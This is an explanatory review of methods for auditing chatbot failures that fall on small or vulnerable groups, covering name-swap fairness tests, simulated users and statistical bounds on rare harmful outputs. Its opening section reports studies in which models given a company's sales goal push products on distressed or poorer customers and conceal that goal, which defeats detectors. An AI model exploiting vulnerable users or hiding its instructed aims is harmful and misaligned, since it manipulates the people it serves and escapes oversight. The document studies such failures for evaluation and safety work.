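The nine open models, from the Mistral, OLMo and Qwen families, pushed the option in 14% of replies without a goal and 54% with one. Three Gemini models pushed it in 87% to 91% of replies with a goal. GPT-6.1-sol was the only model largely unaffected by the goal, pushing the option in about 2% of replies. The table shows the targeting effects in percentage points.

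| Models and instructions | Distress | Lack of money | Little knowledge | Nobody to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, given a goal | +6.7 | +10.4 | −3.4 | 0.0 |
| Open models, told to hide the goal | +0.4 | +10.2 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| Closed models, given a goal | +8.7 | +9.0 | −6.8 | −0.6 |
| Closed models, told to hide the goal | +7.0 | +14.9 | −1.5 | −2.0 |

Twelve of the 15 models targeted distress or lack of money, but the models differed widely. With a stated goal, Gemini-3.6-Flash exploited lack of money 21.6 points more than its control, while GPT-5.4-mini exploited it 6.7 points less than its own and sometimes advised poorer customers against the purchase it was supposed to promote.

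The design gives strong evidence that the disclosure itself changed the replies, since nothing else in the message differed. It doesn't show how often this happens to real customers, because the conversations were invented, each had a single reply, and nobody knows how many companies give their chatbots such goals. The two judges also agreed with each other much less about exploitation than about pushing. But when both human annotators agreed on a reply, the judges' shared verdict matched theirs 96% of the time.

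Jiang and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise exploitation without access to the company's instructions. In a balanced test, where guessing would be right half the time, the best classifier separated exploitative pushes from ordinary sales talk with 79% accuracy from the reply alone and 83% with the customer's message as well. Language models not trained for the task reached 62% at most. The classifiers did clearly worse on a kind of vulnerability missing from their training data, which is a serious weakness for finding groups that nobody has named. When the instructions told the closed models to hide the company's goal, the classifiers' accuracy at telling whether a push came from that goal was close to chance, unless their training data included hidden goals.

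The detectors also failed more often for some groups than for others. For the open models, one detector missed 29% of exploitative pushes aimed at customers short of money, but only 10% of those aimed at customers with plenty of money. If 20% of the pushes aimed at each group were exploitative, the detected rates would be about 14% and 18%, and the poorer customers would wrongly appear to be exploited less often. In a realistic mix where 9% of replies were exploitative, about a third of one detector's flags were false alarms. If its error rates stayed the same and only one reply in a thousand were exploitative, about 98% of its flags would be false alarms.

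### The same prompts under different names

OpenAI ran paired tests on real requests in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 1.1 million prompts that ChatGPT subscribers had written and generated new answers to them as if the users had different names. They compared names typical of men and women, and names typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic and white Americans. They used only the first message of each conversation, because a changed answer could have led the user to write something different next.

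To grade the answers, the researchers gave GPT-4o two answers to the same prompt and asked whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype, and if so, which answer would go to whom. The instructions left out which answer had gone to which name. When an earlier version included this information, GPT-4o labelled almost every difference a harmful stereotype, often even after the researchers had swapped the names.

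Some pairs look stereotyped by chance. If a chatbot suggests engineering projects half the time and education projects half the time whatever the name, a quarter of pairs will give engineering to the man and education to the woman, and another quarter will do the reverse. The researchers therefore measured

net rate = share of pairs that match the stereotype − share that reverse it,

which is zero in this case. McNemar's test compares disagreements in the two directions for the same reason.

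Across random English prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models, but it varied a lot by task. When users asked for a story, the rate was above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The graders found no significant difference in answer quality by gender or race. These results are reassuring for names, although the overall rate again obscures a much higher rate in one place, this time in requests for stories.

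The method also limited how many private conversations people had to read. OpenAI removed personal details from the prompts, had GPT-4o do the grading, and published only totals and generic descriptions. To check the grader, the researchers used prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations and asked paid raters to judge the same pairs of answers. The grader's scores correlated with the average human score at 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. The low rates of racial stereotypes the grader found are therefore less certain than the rates for gender.

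Names are a weak signal for many groups, since no first name suggests aphasia or a recent bereavement. ChatGPT also knew the user's name in only about 15% of conversations. Eloundou and colleagues note that testers can put other attributes, such as age, religion or disability, in the profile that users write for ChatGPT. But they acknowledge that swapping names can't detect failures caused by how a group writes or what it writes about.

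### An inserted signal is not a real user

Every paired test has that limitation. Real members of a group may ask about different subjects, phrase requests differently, and give up earlier or later than other users. Adding "I'm an immigrant" to someone else's prompt doesn't reproduce these differences.

Different signals of the same identity can lead to opposite conclusions. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice in which the right answer never depended on race. They signalled that a user was Black or white through a first name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation or, for Black users, a rewriting in African American Vernacular English.

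In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one signal suggested that Black users got higher or more positive answers while another suggested the opposite, and chance could not easily explain the conflict. An auditor who used only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction of the gap 32% of the time. Many of the gaps were small, so some of these reversals may matter little in practice, but they still make an audit that uses only one signal a poor basis for saying which group a model favours.

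One reason for the conflict is that each signal carries information besides race. Dialect changes the grammar of the request, and an earlier conversation adds length and a topic. The model OLMo-2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models' answers, so it was apparently responding to the wording rather than to an inferred race. The result still matters for people who write in that dialect, because they would get those answers whatever the model infers about them, but it may not apply to Black users who write in standard English.

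Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several signals that real users send and reporting each result separately. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) similarly tests six signals, including conversation histories written by real people and by language models. Another improvement is to start with the group's own messages, which already have the right topics and phrasing, and remove the signal where this doesn't change the request.

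### Where simulated users fail

A language model can simulate users from the group by writing whole conversations in character. These simulated users are useful for suggesting prompts that a tester hadn't thought of. Using them to measure a failure rate requires the model to behave like the group, and the evidence that it does is poor.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared simulated survey answers with those of real people. They gave four models a person's age, education and other characteristics, and asked how that person would answer questions from two large surveys, one American and one covering 63 countries. As a baseline, they used a lookup table of the most common answer among real people with similar characteristics. On the American survey, the best model only tied with the table, at about 59% correct. On the international survey, every model was 11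 to 22 percentage points worse than the table.

The models did better at reproducing the overall spread of answers, especially when asked for probabilities instead of a single answer. A developer who checked only that spread could easily conclude that the simulation worked.

The simulated answers greatly exaggerated the differences between groups, and larger models were no better. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. On a question about government responsibility, people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points in reality and by 74 in one simulation. For the larger Claude model, the typical gap between groups was more than twice the real one, and 28% of the comparisons on the international survey showed a large gap where real people hardly differed.

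An auditor who simulates users to look for differential failure should expect errors similar to those Chen and colleagues found, although their study covered opinion surveys rather than chatbot conversations and did not include very small groups. A model that exaggerates the differences between groups may create failures that real members would never meet. It may also make all the members alike, so a thousand simulated people could give a very narrow interval around a stereotype. The researchers recommend checking any simulation against real answers that it hasn't been fitted to, but a group with only six people in the data has hardly any.

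A study of customer service shows the opposite error, in which simulation hides a gap. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria ask a GPT-4o assistant to carry out retail tasks, such as returning an order. They chose tasks on which simulated users succeeded half the time on average. Speakers of standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time, close to the simulated average, but speakers of African American Vernacular English succeeded only 39.4%. The gap remained significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

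The failures also had different causes. The researchers sampled 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real users. They blamed the assistant alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users and 24% of those with real users. Real users more often misunderstood the task or left out part of it. Simulated users were about twice as likely to use polite phrases. Changing the model that played the user could change the assistant's success rate by nearly 9 percentage points. Some of the mismatch on individual tasks may come from using only five simulated runs to measure each task's difficulty, but that wouldn't explain why the mismatch was larger for one dialect.

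### Measuring cause and frequency separately

Paired tests are good for determining whether a signal causes failures, and the best reply to the objection about inserted signals is to use the tests only for that. Evaluators can then use real traffic or recruited users to measure how often the group encounters those failures.

Developers can also combine the two kinds of evidence to estimate how much of a gap one feature explains. Suppose that in real traffic a group's failure rate is 0.9 percentage points above everyone else's. In a paired test on the group's own prompts, a dialect adds 0.6 points to the failure rate, and 30% of the group's conversations are in that dialect. The dialect then accounts for 0.6 × 30%, or 0.18 points, so fixing the system's response to it would close only a fifth of the gap. The rest must come from something else, such as other features of the group's writing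 or the subjects its members ask about.

Real traffic has the right mix of requests, but it excludes people who gave up on the system, and the logs may not record who belongs to the group. Recruiting participants lets researchers identify group members and ask them what went wrong, but it is slow and expensive for a small group. Seshadri and colleagues aimed for about 40 people in each group but found only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over. Four tasks each gives 88 conversations, which is enough to detect a large gap in ordinary success rates but not a failure that occurs once in a hundred conversations.

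A large general sample doesn't help much either. Akbulut and colleagues used real participants in their manipulation study partly because tests with simulated users are only as reliable as the simulation. But a random sample the size of theirs (about 10,000 people) would include only about 50 members of a group that makes up 0.5% of the population sampled. To reach 300, researchers would have to recruit from the group directly, for example through a patient organisation, and then consider how the organisation's members differ from the rest of the group.

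## Bounding failures that have not been seen

If a tester recruits 300 people from a small group, records one conversation with each, and finds no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the group's true failure rate is no higher than 1%. Auditors can calculate a similar limit for groups they can't identify, using failure-free conversations from all users. When failures are too rare to appear in an ordinary test, researchers can estimate how likely a model is to produce one in answer to each query. None of these methods covers people whose conversations are unlike those in the test.

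### The limit after a clean test

If a system fails a group at rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for any confidence level.

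| Clean conversations from the group | 95% upper limit on its failure rate | Random sample needed if its share is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 4,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 60,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 599,000 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 6 million |

An upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on a group's failure rate therefore requires about 3,000 failure-free conversations from that group, so oversampling is practically essential. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the figure as 2,995 and proposes letting software process documents unsupervised only if the upper limit on its error rate is low enough.

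A small sample can be enough if the tolerated failure rate is high. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false detections among 20 components in a test where there was nothing to detect. The upper limit on the false detection rate was 13.9%, below the 20% that the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate. They restrict the claim to the kinds of component they tested.

A good system can easily fail a test that allows no failures. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, one-tenth of a limit of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure in 2,995 conversations is 26%. Planning for about 4,740 conversations and allowing one failure raises the chance of passing from 74% to 92%. The tester has to choose this plan beforehand, because extending a test after a failure gives a bad system another chance to pass.

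A small sample with no failures is also weak evidence. Suppose an auditor initially considers failure rates of 1% and 0.1% equally likely. After 50 conversations without a failure, the probability of the higher rate drops only from 50% to 39%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes similar calculations for public safety benchmarks. A model that produces harmful output for 1 in 1,000 prompts would complete the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, without a failure 59% of the time. At a rate of 1 in 100, it would do so only 0.5% of the time. The benchmark is therefore adequate for detecting fairly common failures but not rare ones.

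The formula assumes that conversations are independent. If 50 people each have 60 conversations without a failure, the tester can instead treat each person as one observation. With 95% confidence, at most 5.8% of such people would encounter a failure in 60 conversations. This bound holds even if each person's conversations are very similar, but it is much weaker than the 0.1% bound that 3,000 independent conversations would support.

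Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early version of its chatbot, as a report that leaves the unit unclear. The card reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Because the card counts prompts, readers can't calculate the failure rate per response, which matters more to users.

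The grader can also miss failures, so after a clean result the tester has to divide the upper limit on the failure rate by the share of failures the grader detects. If the grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles.

### A limit that needs no group labels

A group's failures are part of the total. If the group has a share *g* of all conversations and a failure rate *a*, it contributes *g* × *a* to the overall rate. Everyone else's contribution can't be negative, so

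*a* ≤ overall rate / *g*.

If a random sample of 10,000 conversations contains no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the overall failure rate is 0.03%. A group that accounts for 0.5% of conversations then has a failure rate of at most 0.03% / 0.5%, or 6%. This is close to the 5.8% limit from 50 conversations without a failure, because a random sample of 10,000 contains about 50 from the group.

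The 6% limit holds even if nobody knows who belongs to the group. It applies simultaneously to every group with at least a 0.5% share, including groups defined by a combination of traits or only by a shared writing style. All these limits follow from a single statement about the overall rate, so they need no correction for multiple tests. Certifying 100 groups separately, with 50 conversations each, would need that correction, which raises each limit to 14.1%, as calculated earlier.

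The share bound quickly becomes useless when failures appear. With 10 failures in 10,000 conversations, the upper limit on the overall rate is 0.17%, so the group's rate could be as high as 34%. An auditor can tighten this limit by checking whether any of the ten failures happened to members of the group. If none did, the limit for the group returns to 6%. This requires labels for only ten conversations, plus an estimate of the group's share from another source. That estimate must be the group's share of conversations, not users. A group that makes up 0.5% of users but chats half as often as other people has a share of about 0.25%, which doubles the limit.

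By the same arithmetic, a very low overall failure rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), replaying past conversations with a new model can't reliably measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurred once in 200,000 messages overall, but only in a group that sends 0.5% of messages, it would occur in 1 in 1,000 of that group's messages.

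### The worst group of a given size

The share bound is pessimistic because it allows for a group made up almost entirely of failed conversations, even though nobody could identify such a group in advance. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) considers only groups that can be identified from recorded attributes (covariates), such as age, region or topic. Each combination of attributes has an expected failure rate. The worst possible rate for a group with a share of at least α is the average expected rate over the fraction α of conversations where that rate is highest.

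Suppose a chatbot's logs record only the topic. Everyday conversations make up 90% of the total and fail 0.05% of the time. Health questions make up 9% and fail 0.3% of the time, and crises make up 1% and fail 3% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.102%.

| Group's minimum share | Highest rate for a group based on topic | Limit from the overall rate alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.84% | 2.0% |
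| 2% | 1.65% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 3% | 10.2% |
| 0.5% | 3% | 20.4% |

The worst group with a 2% share, for example, combines all the crises with an equal number of health questions, and its rate is the average of 3% and 0.3%. Li and colleagues calculate the worst case as

the smallest value, over all η, of [average of max(expected rate − η, 0)] / α + η.

Setting η to zero gives the overall rate divided by α, which is the share bound. The best η is the expected rate at the cutoff for the worst fraction α, which here is 0.3% for a 2% share.

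A developer can also set a maximum acceptable failure rate and find the smallest group size at which the worst case stays within it. If the limit is 1%, every topic-based group with a share of at least 3.9% meets it. Li and colleagues call this minimum share a certificate of robustness.

The certificate doesn't cover groups defined by unrecorded attributes. The system might fail in 20% of crisis conversations with people who write in a certain dialect, even if the average failure rate across all crisis conversations is 3%. Recording more attributes covers more groups but makes the expected rates harder to estimate.

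Li and colleagues estimate the expected rates by training a model on part of the data to predict failures from the attributes. They use the rest of the data to calculate the worst case and correct for errors in the predictions, then swap the parts and average the results. Their bounds on the remaining error are proportional to 1/α, so they double when the group's share, α, is halved.

One test of the method used four models that predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin for 4,788 patients. A simple linear model did about as well as more complex ones, even for the worst 5% of patients, but every model's error was far higher for those patients than on average, up to six times as high.

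A test on satellite images gives better evidence that worst-case estimates are useful. Four models each identified land use with about 60% accuracy in images from before 2014. The model with the best worst-case estimates, which used OpenAI's image model CLIP, did best on images from 2016 to 2018. Its accuracy on images of Africa, where every model did worst, was 38%, compared with 31% to 33% for the others. Choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the earlier images would have meant choosing one that scored 31% on Africa.

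Both tests had plenty of errors for a model to learn from, and even the warfarin study's worst 5% contained about 240 patients. With ten failures in 10,000 conversations, a model could hardly learn which attributes predict failure, so the simple share bound is safer for rare failures.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

A sampled answer either contains a failure or doesn't, but the probability that a prompt elicits a failure, called its elicitation probability, can take any value between 0 and 1. Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test.

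For each test query, they estimate the elicitation probability *p*, for example by sampling many answers and counting those that show the behaviour. They convert it to a score,

score = −log(−log *p*),

and rank the queries. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score estimates the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest estimates the level that one in 100 reaches. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, with the logarithm of "one in how many" on the other axis, and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

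On this scale, a straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log *p* by the same factor. Suppose the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of 0.01% for the riskiest query in 100 and 0.1% for the riskiest in 1,000. In base 10, log *p* has gone from −4 to −3, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast multiplies it by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase.

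| Riskiest query in | log *p* | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% |

The line relies on extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution. The method assumes the Gumbel type, whose tail is straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues justify this choice by analogy with how language models improve during training and by how well it fits, rather than by proof.

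One test of the forecasts used requests for dangerous information. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler log-normal method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a system look safer than it is.

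The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the forecasts outside the factor of ten were wrong by more than a thousandfold on average. The method also gives no interval around its forecast, so it can't replace an upper limit.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other wordings of the same answer. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the highest probability would exceed one half. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends this work by training AI agents so that forecasts of their worst behaviour become more accurate.

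### Sampling from an altered model

Measuring a small elicitation probability takes many samples. If a model gives a harmful answer to a query once in 10,000 times, 500 samples have only a 5% chance of including one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They sample answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration:

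estimated probability = average of [*h* × probability of the answer under the original model / its probability under the altered model],

where *h* is 1 if a judge marks the answer as harmful and 0 if not. Suppose half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely as under the original model. In 500 samples, about 250 answers are harmful and each counts as 1/5,000. The sum is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10,000.

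To alter the model, the researchers adjust its internal activations, for example by weakening a pattern associated with refusing requests. They can also blend the altered model's word choices with the original model's, or let the original model finish an answer the altered model began. An automatic search picks the combination expected to give the most precise estimates.

Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Estimates from 1,000 samples of the altered model generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and across all tests the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, though they tested only 20 questions of each kind. The comparison on harmful requests left out any request that produced no harmful answers in the 10,000 ordinary samples, so it doesn't establish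 how accurate the method is for the rarest failures.

Importance sampling can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose half of a model's failures are of a kind that the altered version almost never produces. A sample of 500 from that version will usually contain none of these, and the estimate will be about half the true value. Very occasionally, one will appear with a huge weight and make the estimate far too high. These errors balance out over many repetitions, but a tester normally runs the method once. Importance sampling also does not correct the judge's mistakes, and even rare false alarms can hide a true rate of 1 in 10,000.

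The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor usually can't apply it to a commercial chatbot. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative that needs only the model's answers. It divides a rare event into a series of more common ones, so a probability of 1 in 1,000 might become three steps of 1 in 10. At each step, it keeps the prompts with the most extreme answers and searches for similar prompts that go further. The researchers used it to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers.

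### Groups missing from the test

A group's failure rate is the average elicitation probability over the queries its members send. Plain repeated sampling, importance sampling and forecasts can't make up for queries missing from the test. Suppose a chatbot fails half the time when a query contains a certain phrase and never fails otherwise. If 2% of a group's queries contain the phrase, the group's failure rate is 1%. A test with 50 of the group's queries has a 36% chance of including none with the phrase, and the estimate would then be zero even with a million answers sampled for each query.

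Rewording a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, usually without changing the meaning. For one request, the worst of the 25 versions raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. A typical rewording has a smaller effect. But members of a group may share a way of phrasing things, and if that phrasing makes harmful answers more likely, many of them would be affected.

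A forecast from everyone's queries can also miss a small group. A test of 100 random queries has a 61% chance of including none from a group with a 0.5% share. The fitted line would then describe only how risk varies across other people's queries. A separate forecast for the group avoids this but needs enough of its queries. When Jones and colleagues forecast the risk of the riskiest query in 10,000, they were typically off by a factor of about 140 using 100 queries and 19 using 1,000. With 1,000 queries from the group, a tester can already put an upper limit of 0.3% on the group's failure rate if one sampled answer to each query shows no failure.

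Kaur explains that a perfect result on unrepresentative queries proves nothing about users, because all the failures could lie among queries that users send often but the test almost never includes. The study compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Real queries from ordinary users are also an incomplete standard, since they may include few deliberate attacks. Eshra and colleagues generate their prompts artificially and warn that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

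Replaying real conversations is the best approach for most users. OpenAI used it to predict how often its models would show 20 kinds of bad behaviour after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, though OpenAI says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. But it used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models, and people who discuss a crisis or an illness may be more likely to refuse. Past conversations also leave out anyone who starts using the product after the new release.

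The missing people can matter more than any statistical uncertainty. Suppose a tester has 3,000 clean conversations from a group, but a tenth of the group's conversations come from people who never allow their data to be used. The limit of 0.1% applies to the other nine-tenths. Without further assumptions, the limit for the whole group is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.1%.

More conversations from the people already in the data would barely lower the bound on the failure rate. The tester needs a few conversations from people missing from the data, and could perhaps get them by paying volunteers.

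### What a developer could claim

"We found no failures" isn't enough for a regulator to judge a system. In a preliminary review of nine public safety documents, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of failures and the exact number of tests. A useful claim also names the failure, the group, the model version, the source of the conversations and the people they leave out. For example:

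"In May 2026 we tested version 4 with 3,400 adults who had disclosed suicidal thoughts. We recruited them through two charities, and each had one conversation. Version 4 offered a source of help every time, according to our grader, which catches 90% of failures. With 95% confidence, the failure rate for people recruited this way is below 1 in 1,000. We did not test teenagers or conversations in languages other than English."

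In this invented statement, dividing 3 by 3,400 gives 0.088%, and allowing for the failures the grader misses raises it to 0.098%. The developer should also report any earlier tests that failed. Kaur also recommends trying the test on a model known to have the fault, because a clean result means little if the test would have missed a real problem.

Users need a shorter version, and a count is probably easier to understand than a confidence level. If the group has 100,000 conversations a month, a limit of 1 in 1,000 still allows up to about 100 failures a month. For a group with only 50 clean conversations, the developer should say it found no failures but can't rule out a rate as high as 1 in 17. If the test included nobody from the group, the developer should say the test provides no evidence of how often the system fails them.
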